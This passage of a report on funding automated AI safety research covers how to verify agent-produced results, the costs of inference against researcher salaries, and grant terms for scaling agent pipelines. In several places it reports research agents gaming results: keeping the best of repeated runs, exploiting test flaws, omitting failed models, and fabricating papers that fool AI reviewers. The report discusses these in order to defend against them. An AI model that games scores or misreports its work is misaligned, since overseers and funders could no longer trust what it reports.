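Gusev and Bernal Neira also doubt that asking people to approve everything would work. A researcher whose career depends on how much they review is tempted to approve work they haven't read, and their signature doesn't show whether they read it.

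Careful reading can miss many errors. *DiscoveryAgent* reports an experiment in which eight people each spent an hour on a paper written by an agent. The researchers had altered the paper so that some of its claims no longer matched the code or the records. Four people had only the paper and the code, and between them they found one of the planted errors. The other four could also question an AI auditor that searched the complete record of the project, and they made 14 such finds. At $150 an hour, the people's time cost $600 per find without the auditor and about $43 with it.

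The groups were tiny, so these prices are very rough. The August write-ups are also shorter than a full paper and contain no results to misreport. But the experiment suggests that spending $240,000 on reading alone could leave many errors in place, and that some of the money would be better spent on well-organised records and tools to search them.

### Repeating the experiment

Repeating an experiment can show whether a good result was luck, which reading the agent's work usually can't. Suppose a method's score typically varies by 5 points from one run to the next. An agent that runs it ten times and keeps the best score will gain about 8 points without improving the method. Reporting the average of a fresh set of runs would remove this gain. In the August study, a repeat took about 30 minutes of training on one chip and almost no human time.

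However, repeating an experiment on the same data doesn't expose a flaw in the test. If an agent has found a pattern that reveals the answers, its method will work just as well the second time. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using new datasets, which cost more because someone has to find or build them.

Agents can do some of the checking. In a genetics study in *DiscoveryAgent*, an agent reported that one group of genes was more likely than others to make good drug targets. Audit agents repeated the analysis with an independent list of targets, then allowed for how thoroughly scientists had studied each gene. Most of the effect weakened, because well-studied genes are more likely to appear on such lists. The original agent hadn't considered this explanation, so checking whether the paper matched the code would not have revealed the problem.

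Agents can also find mistakes in automatic checks. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a program that was supposed to certify solutions to a standard set of 289 optimisation problems. The agents first reported 269 certified results. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected, which left only 188 certified results. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203. None of the rejected results turned out to be false, but the program had not properly justified them. The two researchers say that agents found every error they know of in the work before any person had looked at it, but they did not do a full human review for comparison.

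Agents don't have to meet a very high standard of reproducibility to match published research. In a 2018 study, researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent. By contrast, an agent can leave a complete record of what it did, so someone repeating the work can start from the same files.

### Can AI reviewers replace people?

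AI reviewers are already good at finding many kinds of planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. The best caught 71 percent of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81 percent in machine learning papers. In older trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, human reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. The trials used different errors, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to assume people are better at this task.

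The choice of reviewer matters. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 percent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 percent. Misused citations were especially hard to spot in astrophysics. The best system had to retrieve and read the cited papers and still found fewer than half, and no other system found more than 27 percent.

Using several reviewers helps if they notice different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, while all the systems together found 93. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when a team pools several reviewers. When people checked 270 automatic error reports for *YouRA* (2026), only 75 percent were right. Of the reports of citations that didn't exist, about half were right.

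Asking reviewers to vote is less useful if they tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that their nine votes were only about as informative as two independent ones. A team would probably learn more from adding a second model made by another company than from adding eight more copies of the first.

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying because research agents may also leave out important information. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, reported the best one and barely mentioned the others. A reader of such a paper would see nothing wrong with the numbers.

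Reviewers can catch more when they have access to the full record. In another *DiscoveryAgent* experiment, researchers took 50 claims from an agent's report and falsified 25. They scored AI auditors using F1, which combines the share of false claims found with the share of accusations that were correct. A perfect auditor scores 1. The best auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's organised records and 0.268 with only the report. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Luo et al., 2026) found a similar gap. Audits of a balanced set of cases were 53.7 percent accurate from the paper alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5 percent accurate with files from the work itself.

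Agents may also learn to write whatever the reviewer will accept. In tests from the same paper, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of fabricated papers that researchers had designed to fool them. If agents can see a reviewer's verdict and try again, they can game it like any other score.

AI review can still make human review far cheaper. Suppose 39 of the August study's 1,601 methods involved cheating, and an AI reviewer catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. A person would then read 109 write-ups, 31 of them real cases, at a cost of about $16,000, and eight cases would be missed. Missing eight may be acceptable in a search for better training methods, where a bad method will probably fail a later test, but it would be much harder to accept if the results were evidence that a powerful model was safe to release.

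Reviewers also have to do more than find errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

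## Comparing the cost of agent work with a hire

The agents in Wen and colleagues' April study cost about $22 an hour, or $18,000 in all. Two of the study's authors also attempted the task themselves, which would have cost about $16,800 at $150 an hour. The agents cost about a seventh as much per hour, but the totals are similar because the agents ran for far longer, 800 hours in all. Neither the hourly price nor the total reflects that the agents' best method was also far better than the authors'.

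A more useful measure is what a funder pays for each result that turns out to be sound:

cost per usable result = (agent-hours × price + experiment hardware + human hours × wage) ÷ results that survive checking

Agent-hours include the time agents spend waiting for experiments. The price is the cost of inference for one agent-hour. Experiment hardware means the chips used to train and test models, and this term is zero if the quoted price already includes them. Human hours cover setting up, steering, checking and writing up. The wage is what an hour of a researcher's time costs the employer, which is more than the researcher's pay. A result survives checking if it holds up on fresh data and in a repeat of the experiment. Failed attempts add to the numerator only.

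Failures matter most on long tasks. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, estimated what agents cost per hour of work, measured by the time a person would need for the same task. His estimates ranged from $0.40 to $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. One model, GPT-5, cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Those models are now out of date, and the method probably overstates their cost, because it uses the largest budget an agent could spend on a task and many successes need less. But at the task lengths METR uses to rate models, the agents failed half the time, so a success cost at least twice as much as an attempt.

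*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, an online essay, discusses a model in which an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete only one in 16 eight-hour tasks. On average, a success would take two attempts (four hours of work) on the short task and 16 attempts (128 hours) on the long one, so a task four times as long would cost 32 times as much. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes should do better. The essay concludes that on complex tasks, human verification costs more than computing.

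### What the published prices include

| Work | Price per hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten faults (August) | $4 per agent | Inference only |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (April) | $22 per agent | Inference and chips |
| Attack on HAWK (July) | About $1,700 for the whole project | Inference for several agents |
| Human researcher (August) | $150 | Pay |

Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

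Token prices don't explain the difference between $4 and $22. The agents in the two studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists both at $5 per million input tokens. If the April agents used as much inference per hour as the August ones, about $18 of their $22 was spent on chips.

The August agents also spent much of their time waiting for the small model to train, which took roughly 30 of the about 96 minutes each agent needed per method. They used hardly any tokens while they waited. The agents working on HAWK waited less, since most of their work was mathematical reasoning and reading earlier papers.

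They also ran on a much more expensive model, Mythos Preview. Its output tokens cost more than $100 per million, over four times as much as those of Opus 4.8. That figure follows from the price of Claude Fable 5, which went on sale in June at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic described this as less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

The HAWK price is about 420 times the August price. Tokens were at least four times as expensive, so the remaining factor of at most about 100 came from running more agents and having each one use more tokens. Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents, but if there were 20 throughout, the price was about $83 per agent-hour.

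The work with the highest hourly cost in the table may still have been the best value. At the salaries below, $100,000 would pay a researcher for about four months, and two years of expert review had missed the attack. But Anthropic has given costs only for its successes. If it also spent money on searches that found nothing, the cost per result was higher.

### The full cost of one run

In the August study, five agents worked for 48 hours each, a total of 240 agent-hours. At $4 per agent-hour, inference cost $960, or $6.40 for each of about 150 methods. A funder who saw only that figure might greatly underestimate the cost of alignment research.

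The rest of the bill depends on assumptions. Chen and colleagues gave each agent one H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Rental prices vary, so the table uses an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, and it includes a sixth chip for scoring. It also includes 40 hours of setup to find benchmarks, read sample questions, write the scoring code and test the original model. Reading a selection of the agents' write-ups takes about 17 hours per fault under the plan in the previous section. New tests, repeats and writing up take another 23 hours.

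| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 | $960 |
| Chips | 6 chips × 48 hours × $4 | $1,152 |
| Setting up | 40 hours × $150 | $6,000 |
| Reading write-ups | 17 hours × $150 | $2,550 |
| New tests, repeats and writing up | 23 hours × $150 | $3,450 |
| Total | | $14,112 |

Paying people accounts for 85 percent of the total cost, and inference for 7 percent. Even if chips cost the $18 per agent-hour that the April figures suggest, people would still account for 69 percent. A second run on the same fault could reuse the tests and would cost about $8,100, most of it still for people.

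The $960 for inference probably leaves out the study's other agents, such as the monitors, but doubling it would raise the total by only 7 percent. The number of usable results affects the comparison far more. All ten of the study's reported methods passed its check on general abilities, but about half would probably have failed a stricter one. If half of all runs produce a usable method, each usable method costs about $28,000.

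Chips sometimes cost more than human work. Chen and colleagues' week-long searches on larger models each used 96 chips. At the same prices, a search would cost about $8,000 in inference and $64,500 in chips. With another 80 hours of human work, chips would make up about three-quarters of the bill.

Inference was the largest expense in a second cryptography project, which Anthropic describes alongside HAWK. The agents improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The inference also cost about $100,000, and Claude wrote a billion tokens. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. If they spent 320 hours in total, their time was worth $48,000 at $150 an hour. HAWK was much easier to check because people could test the attack by running it.

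### Where token prices are going

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's best generally available model costs $8 for a million input tokens and $40 for a million output tokens. Its predecessor, Fable 5, cost $10 and $50. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most work, costs half as much as Fable 5.2.

The price of re-reading matters more for agents because they re-read their records at every step. Anthropic charges a lower rate, called the cache read rate, for text the model has recently processed. This rate was $1 per million tokens for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75 percent cut in September, and the rate is now $0.20.

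Suppose an agent re-reads a record of 200,000 tokens at each step and writes 1,000 more. On Fable 5, re-reading cost $0.20 and writing cost $0.05. On Fable 5.2, they cost $0.04 each. The total per step fell from $0.25 to $0.08, or 68 percent, although the main token prices fell by only 20 percent. These figures leave out a small charge for storing the new text. Similarly, Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, although its token prices are only 20 percent lower.

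A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares costs on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task on its "high" effort setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 on its maximum setting. Both succeeded on roughly 45 percent of tasks, so an acceptable change cost about $15 with Fable and $28 with Opus. On its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than on a cheaper setting.

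Over a longer period, prices have moved in both directions. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, though flagship models' prices followed a different trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) looked at the cost of completing whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but the cost of running the newest models rose three- to eighteenfold a year because they were larger and used more tokens to reason.

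Buyers of the newest models sometimes pay a lot for a small improvement. Fable 5 scored 5.7 percent higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard set of benchmarks, but running them cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

The price of older abilities may also start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that models below some size can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so benchmark results may overstate how fast costs are falling.

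If the price of inference keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, the $960 of inference in the August run will cost between $96 and $192 in a year. That would reduce the run's total cost by about 6 percent at most. Cutting the human work from 80 hours to 74 would save slightly more. If a team always moves to the newest model, its inference bill could rise instead. An eighteenfold rise over a year would bring it to about $17,000, more than the cost of the human work.

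### What a safety researcher costs

In 2026, METR advertised a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* post, and more for exceptional candidates. Its more specialised *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* post pays $402,048 to $578,583. In 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, so the bottom of its range for researchers has since risen by 58 percent and the top by 23 percent. METR's *Careers* page describes its salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, so it is an expensive example.

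Employers also pay for benefits, payroll taxes, offices and administration. If these add 30 percent to salary, a METR researcher paid in the middle of the range costs $455,000 a year.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives staff costs that include overheads. Forethought is a non-profit that studies strategy for advanced AI, so its staff need fewer chips than a technical team. It budgeted $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff in 2026, or $317,000 each. In a larger budget, another $1 million paid for 3.09 more, or about $324,000 each. Not all of the staff are researchers, but the second figure shows roughly how much an organisation's costs rise with each extra hire, which is what a funder needs to know.

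A $300,000 donation pays for a researcher for nearly a year at Forethought's average cost, or about two-thirds of a year at METR's. Holidays, meetings and administration take up part of that time. If $300,000 buys 1,600 hours of research, each hour costs $187.50, which is 25% more than the $150 in the August study.

### Where the next $300,000 should go

If a team's researchers have no spare time, every new agent project needs additional hours of human work as well as tokens and chips. The table shows how a funder would divide the money if that work costs $187.50 an hour.

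| Project | Inference | Chips | Human hours | Share of new money for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August run on a small model | $960 | $1,152 | 80 | 88% |
| Week-long search on a large model | $8,064 | $64,512 | 80 | 17% |
| AES attack | $100,000 | Not reported | 320 | 38% |

Spending the whole $300,000 on tokens and chips would pay for 142 small-model runs, but those runs would also need about 11,400 hours of human work, or a year's work from seven researchers. Spending it all on a researcher would provide enough time for 20 runs but leave nothing for the $42,000 of tokens and chips those runs need. The best split is about $263,000 for people and $37,000 for tokens and chips, which pays for 17 runs.

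The answer changes if the team already has people with time to spare. With 1,000 spare hours, a team could supervise about 12 small-model runs and would need only $26,000 for computing. The same hours would be enough to check three projects like the AES attack, which would use $300,000 of inference. So before making an offer, a funder should ask how many hours of human work each project needs and who will do it. A team working on large models may need chips far more than tokens.

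Hiring is the better use of the money if agents are already producing write-ups faster than staff can read them, or if the research has no reliable score, so somebody has to judge every result. It makes more sense to spend on inference if results are quick to check, as they were with HAWK, or if the organisation can't find a suitable candidate. In most other cases the money should go on both. A new researcher will also want to use agents, and at $600 a day, which is what OpenAI's median researcher uses, that would add about $138,000 to the cost of the hire over 230 working days.

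Agent work also has to be cheaper than having a researcher do the job without agents. It is cheaper if

human hours saved > (inference + experiment hardware) ÷ wage

For a small-model run, tokens and chips cost $2,112, so the agents need to save about 11 hours of a researcher's time to cover that cost. Supervising them takes another 80 hours, so using agents makes sense if a researcher would need more than 91 hours to find an equally good method alone. The AES attack took 320 hours to check and would have to save another 533 to cover its cost, so it was worth paying for only if experts would have needed more than about 850 hours without agents. That seems plausible, given how long cryptographers have been improving this kind of attack. These thresholds are slightly too high, because a researcher working alone would need some chips too.

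These calculations assume that producing results is the hardest part, but a team may also run out of worthwhile faults with good tests. Seventeen more runs on faults other teams have already worked on could be worth less than one researcher who finds a new fault and builds the first test for it.

### What a hire brings that an agent doesn't

The calculation counts only a researcher's own 1,600 hours of labour a year, but employers also expect senior staff to guide other people's work. In *Member of Technical Staff*, METR asks for someone to set a team's research agenda, hire and develop researchers, and notice early when work is going wrong. Buying inference this year doesn't train anyone to supervise next year's agents. But if a researcher hired now can supervise two newcomers after three years, the team could eventually gain another 3,200 hours a year, provided that donors pay the newcomers'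 salaries.

New staff take up other people's time at first. A senior researcher who spends five hours a week with a newcomer gives up about 230 hours a year, enough to supervise nearly three small-model runs. If the newcomer also works at half speed, the net gain in the first year is about 570 hours rather than 1,600. A funder who needs results within 12 months might reasonably prefer to pay for inference.

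People can also take responsibility for a finding. In its cyberforensics job advertisement, METR asks for findings that "hold up to scrutiny" and lists regulatory or expert-witness work as useful experience. If a safety organisation reports that a company's model tried to deceive its users, the company may dispute the finding. Somebody then has to explain the evidence, answer questions in public and correct any mistakes. An agent can help prepare the answers, but unlike a person, it has no reputation or career at stake if they are wrong.

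A funder can lose its investment in a hire who leaves, and AI companies compete for the same people. If the hire moves to another safety organisation, the first employer loses their experience but the field keeps it. If they leave research altogether after a year, the funder has paid $300,000 for perhaps 570 useful hours, or more than $500 an hour.

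## Structuring a grant for agent work

In his April 2026 post *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, proposed a grant that grows each time agents show that they can turn more money into more safety. He suggested it as a way to find out how the field could usefully spend $1 billion on computing, a question he had raised in a 2025 essay.

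He wants funders to announce such grants openly. He thinks funders have been so cautious that few applicants would think to ask for this much. The people best suited to running a project this large also tend to have other good options, such as starting an ordinary company.

### Three grants of increasing size

The applicant first describes a pipeline that could absorb far more money, and preferably shows some early results. The funder then pays $5 million for one year, of which $3 million goes on model access, rented chips and fine-tuning. If the pipeline improves as spending rises, the funder pays another $14 million, and if it keeps improving, $108 million. Hobbhahn thinks the $108 million could follow the $14 million within a few months. The team must publish enough detail for others to benefit. It could then help AI companies adopt the method, join one of them, start a business or try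 to raise $1 billion.

| Grant | Computing | People and overheads | Share for computing | Computing per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 60% | $281 |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 71% | $469 |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 93% | $2,344 |

The last column uses the earlier price of $187.50 for an hour of a researcher's time. From the smallest grant to the largest, spending on computing rises 33-fold but spending on people rises only fourfold, so people have to handle about eight times as much computing per hour of work.

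The small-model runs in Anthropic's August study cost about $26 in tokens and chips for each hour of human work. The attack on the weakened AES cipher cost about $310 per hour, and the week-long search on a large model about $900. The $5 million grant is therefore within the range of existing projects, but the $108 million grant would have much less human supervision per dollar than any of them had.

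That could work if the team spends the money on bigger experiments, since a run on a large model uses more chips without giving people more to read, but it would fail if the team bought more small runs. At August prices, $100 million would pay for about 47,000 small runs, which would need some 2,400 researchers for a year. The $8 million would pay for only 27 researchers. Hobbhahn gives these amounts only as an example and expects them to vary, but a funder should ask any applicant with a similar budget how 27 people would keep up.

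### The scaling condition

Before the work starts, the funder and the team agree on what evidence would justify the next grant. Hobbhahn calls this the scaling condition. By default, it is a plot of a proxy for safety against the money spent on the pipeline. Before paying the $108 million, the funder might ask for four more points on the plot, with little or no sign of diminishing returns.

Both sides also have to believe that the team isn't gaming the proxy, which is the hard part. One proxy the post gives as an example is the number of seriously misaligned "features" that interpretability tools find in a model, with an expert confirming that they are distinct and alarming. One reader questioned this because even a well-behaved model has to recognise terrible behaviour, and so presumably has features for it.

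Suppose a team uses agents to improve an automated auditor, a program that looks for hidden faults in other models. The team has planted 400 faults in a set of practice models, and its proxy is the share of those faults that the auditor finds. The funder has paid a different group to plant 400 faults in models the team never sees.

| Total spent on computing | Practice faults found | Held-out faults found |
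|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 40% | 35% |
| $500,000 | 50% | 43% |
| $1,000,000 | 60% | 46% |
| $2,000,000 | 70% | 46% |

On the practice models, each doubling of spending adds ten points. If the condition mentioned only these models, the team would have earned its $14 million. But on the held-out models, the team found no more faults with $2 million than with $1 million. With 400 faults, luck can easily shift the difference between two scores by up to 7 points, so there could be a real improvement of 3 or 4 points that the table doesn't show, but probably not one of 10.

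The funder should hold back the $14 million and let the team use some of the $1 million it still has for computing. Someone should first compare the faults the auditor found with the ones it missed. Perhaps the team planted all its faults in the same way and the auditor has learned to spot the traces. If so, the team could plant new faults by several methods and try again. It would also need a new held-out set, because what people learned from the old one has shaped the auditor. If the score on the new set rises with spending, the funder can pay the $14 million. If it doesn't, the funder should stop, having spent $5 million instead of the full $127 million.

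Hobbhahn accepts that teams might end up gaming every proxy they try. He considers that outcome useful negative evidence and a reason to end the programme. But a funder gets this evidence only if it pays for a test that the team doesn't control.

A percentage also can't rise above 100. If the auditor's score rises ten percentage points each time spending doubles, it will find every practice fault once the team has spent $16 million. After that, nobody could use the plot to justify spending another $100 million unless somebody planted harder faults. A count of failures has no upper limit, but agents can inflate it with trivial ones.

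The reader who questioned the "features" example also argued that $100 million is a large enough share of the field's funding that success on the proxy should mean solving a noticeable part of the problem. A funder can't infer that from a rising score on the proxy, so before making the largest grant, it could ask two or three AI companies whether they would use the auditor before releasing a model and what result would make them delay the release.

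### Which research could use the money

Hobbhahn considers monitoring, or checking what models do for signs of misbehaviour, one of the most obvious candidates for agent work. Researchers can generate huge numbers of examples, and agents can play both attacker and defender in the contest he suggested in 2025. He thinks researchers can find a reasonable score for almost any part of the problem. His company, Apollo, is building a monitoring product, so he has a commercial interest in this choice, though his reasons match the evidence on scorable research.

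Automated auditing also has a metric to improve, such as the number of serious failures the agents can provoke. Hobbhahn finds Petri's test situations unrealistic and too similar to each other, and has in mind a much better version. Agents with access to a model's internals could look for misaligned concepts as well as bad behaviour. Auditing needs data that closely resembles the environments companies use to train models, and he warns against training models on the same situations that auditors use to test them.

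He expects more difficulty with behavioural tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Agents would combine a library of realistic situations with a list of possible failures. With 200 situations and 50 failures, they could write 10,000 tests, but the tests would not necessarily be realistic or valid.

Hobbhahn calls automated conceptual research the "holy grail" but is much less sure how to do it. He finds current models surprisingly bad at it, as though they were trying to produce any answer rather than a good one. Training might help, but whoever grades the answers would have to understand the subject. He suggests exploratory projects, such as collecting what alignment researchers know in a form that models can use, and expects many of these projects to fail early.

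Resolution, a non-profit that launched in June 2026 to work on alignment theory and experiments, is more optimistic about theory. Its founders argue that theory allows more automation because agents' work then has to pass two different checks, proof and experiment. They cite the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, as evidence that models are ready.

The two positions are closer than they look, because "conceptual research" covers several kinds of work. Models have become much better at mathematics since April, so proving clearly stated theorems probably belongs higher on Hobbhahn's list now. The same argument doesn't apply to choosing what to prove. Resolution notes that good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that its own proofs will describe simplified systems. A computer could confirm such a proof, but people would still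 have to decide whether it applies to a real model.

### Who should receive the money

Better automated conceptual research could also help companies make AI more capable, since both involve questions without clear answers. Hobbhahn replies that somebody will have to do this work anyway, because most leading companies' plans for aligning very capable AI rely on automated research. That is a weak argument for donating, since a donor achieves little by funding work that would happen regardless. His better reply is that he expects some gains to be specific to safety, just as specialised training makes a good coding agent even better at cybersecurity. A funder can test this after each grant by measuring how much the new method helps with safety problems compared with ordinary machine learning research.

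He also wants these teams to be careful about what they publish and willing to shut down if their work helps capabilities more than safety. The caution about publishing conflicts with his rule that every team must publish the relevant details, so the funder needs to decide in advance which takes priority.

Hobbhahn would let companies apply. He thinks they might be better at working on this scale, while non-profits might be more likely to stay true to their mission, and he isn't sure which matters more. A company would receive a restricted grant to spend only on the agreed project. But if it had already planned to put $3 million of its own into that project, it could accept the grant and spend that money on something else. A funder can ask to see the existing budget and require the company to keep contributing.

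The question affects Apollo too. Manifund, a platform that gives individuals small budgets for making grants, estimates in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that Apollo raised about $20 million that year as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

Resolution chose to work outside the AI companies, even though they have more money, more chips and the best models. Companies can also run agents on unfinished versions of their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. But if Resolution finds that alignment is harder than people hope, it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. Its founders also believe that safety teams inside companies have settled on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

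Resolution says AI companies may refuse to share their newest models with outside groups that lack strong security, or may not be free to share them at all. A large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects, but a team of seven on a $5 million grant can't. Donors should still generally prefer outside groups, because AI companies can already afford agents for improving their own training but have less reason to pay for research that might show their products are unsafe.

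### Too few people to assess proposals

Coefficient Giving says it can't hire enough people to review grant applications. In a May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers estimated that a new hire would probably direct over $30 million in grants in their first year, and perhaps over $100 million. The grantmaker added that when the team makes one fewer hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. The team had already closed one call for proposals to give staff more time to find founders for new projects.

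A commenter found this puzzling, since he could name five organisations that might each use another $10 million. He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, hires people for a month or two and gives out millions on their advice. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that organisations like those five may want other donors, may fall below Coefficient Giving's bar for extra money, or may be waiting for a review. Searching for founders also takes far more time than answering applications.

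Large grants for computing should ease the shortage of grantmakers, because assessing a $108 million grant doesn't take 20 times as long as assessing a $5 million one. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving will give about $1 billion to AI safety this year with 70 staff, or $14 million each. At that rate, $108 million would occupy nearly eight people for a year, but one person who already knows the pipeline could probably handle it in a few months. The idea may especially appeal to the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million with two staff, according to the same rough figures.

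A grantmaker who is good at judging people and plans may still be unable to tell whether a proxy measures safety. Before signing the grant, a funder could pay two outside researchers to look for flaws in the proxy. At 100 hours each, they would cost $37,500, less than 1 percent of a $5 million grant. The work would also take time from their own research, and the more attention the funder's staff give to agent projects, the less they have for everything else.

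Funders can make small grants before committing the $5 million. In 2023, Manifund's part-time grantmakers gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Most such grants won't turn out so well, but a similar sum would let a team test its pipeline before it applies for the full amount.

### What funders offer now

The $5 million grant would have fitted into an existing programme. *Request for Proposals* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set aside about $40 million for technical safety research. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from API credits (prepaid access to a company's models) to the launch of a new organisation. Applicants began with 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. A full proposal took about two months, though some requests for research expenses could go faster.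 The call set a high bar for conceptual research and welcomed tests of methods for monitoring and constraining AI, priorities similar to those in Hobbhahn's ranking.

Coefficient Giving now encourages some existing grantees to request larger computing budgets. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also reports that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, the team approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Fast approval helps a team that has just met its scaling condition, but review by one additional person gives little protection against scaling a grant on the basis of a bad proxy.

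Coefficient Giving's July grant to Resolution is the closest thing to Hobbhahn's proposal. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant pays for tokens, chips for small and medium experiments, and salaries well above non-profit norms. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to confirm it.

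Two-thirds of Resolution's $160 million is guaranteed, whereas the team in Hobbhahn's plan starts with $5 million of a possible $127 million, or 4 percent. Resolution gets the other $52 million if it can hire people and needs more computing, while Hobbhahn's team would have to show better results to get more. Resolution's terms make sense because a theory group has no reliable score for its results, and senior researchers would hesitate to leave good jobs for a one-year grant. The disadvantage is that Resolution could use all $160 million well by its own standards before anybody knows whether agents made much difference.

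Other programmes are far smaller. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, for safety research on models that anyone can download. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered cash, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, with priority for "AI-first" projects. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) took applications for grants of up to $1 million over one or two years. None of these appears to promise a team ten times more money if its method keeps improving.

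### Cash or credits

Credits are easy for an AI company to give, because running a model costs it less than customers pay. They also arrive quickly and need little oversight, since the recipient can spend them only on the company's models. For a team that already planned to buy $50,000 of the company's tokens, credits up to that amount are worth as much as cash.

Credits can be worth much less to a team without spare staff. If credits covered all the tokens and chips, $50,000 would pay for 23 runs like those in August. Those runs would also need about 1,840 hours of human work, which would cost $345,000 and can't be paid for with credits. The team might use a small part of the credits well and waste the rest on runs that nobody checks.

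Credits also tie a team to one supplier. A team with cash can switch if a rival cuts its prices or releases a better model, and it can use a second company's model to review the first one's work. Depending on a company for free access is also awkward for a group that studies that company's models, especially if the company can decline to renew the access after an unwelcome finding.

AI companies can avoid some of these problems by giving cash through a third party. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created. UK AISI says it selected the work that received the fund's first 60 awards, and that the fund's other backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

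Promising cash is also risky if the donor's wealth is in AI shares, because a team could meet every condition for its $108 million after the funder has lost the money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One respondent reported Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

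### Terms for a first grant

The following terms would suit a $5 million grant for the automated auditor, and most would carry over to other scorable work.

1. The team can move money from computing to salaries without asking. If unread results would take its staff more than a month to check, it stops starting new runs until they catch up.
2. The team chooses its practice tests, and an outside group owns the held-out ones. The outside group reports a single score, at most four times a year. A further set of tests covers general abilities, as in Anthropic's August study.
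3. The next grant depends on the held-out score rising by at least five points for each of two successive doublings in spending. The test needs about 800 faults to distinguish a rise of that size from luck.
4. The funder decides within 30 days of receiving the results. Whatever it decides, it pays three months of salaries and overheads, about $500,000, so that the team doesn't lose its staff while waiting.
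5. A team that stops early keeps half of its unspent computing money for other safety research. Without this term, the team has a reason to use up its tokens on a method that it knows has stalled.
6. The funder states whether it has already set aside the next $14 million, and whether that money is in cash or shares.
7. The team publishes its methods, its full costs and the number of attempts it made, including failures. An outsider whom both sides name in the contract decides whether any detail is too dangerous to release.
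8. The team receives cash and can change suppliers. It discloses any credits, discounts or early access it gets from a company whose models it studies.
9. If the recipient is a company, it keeps the grant in a separate account and gives other safety researchers a free licence to whatever the grant paid for. It can still sell a product based on the work, but it can't charge the field for using the auditor that donors have already bought.

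## Forecasting how much money the field can absorb

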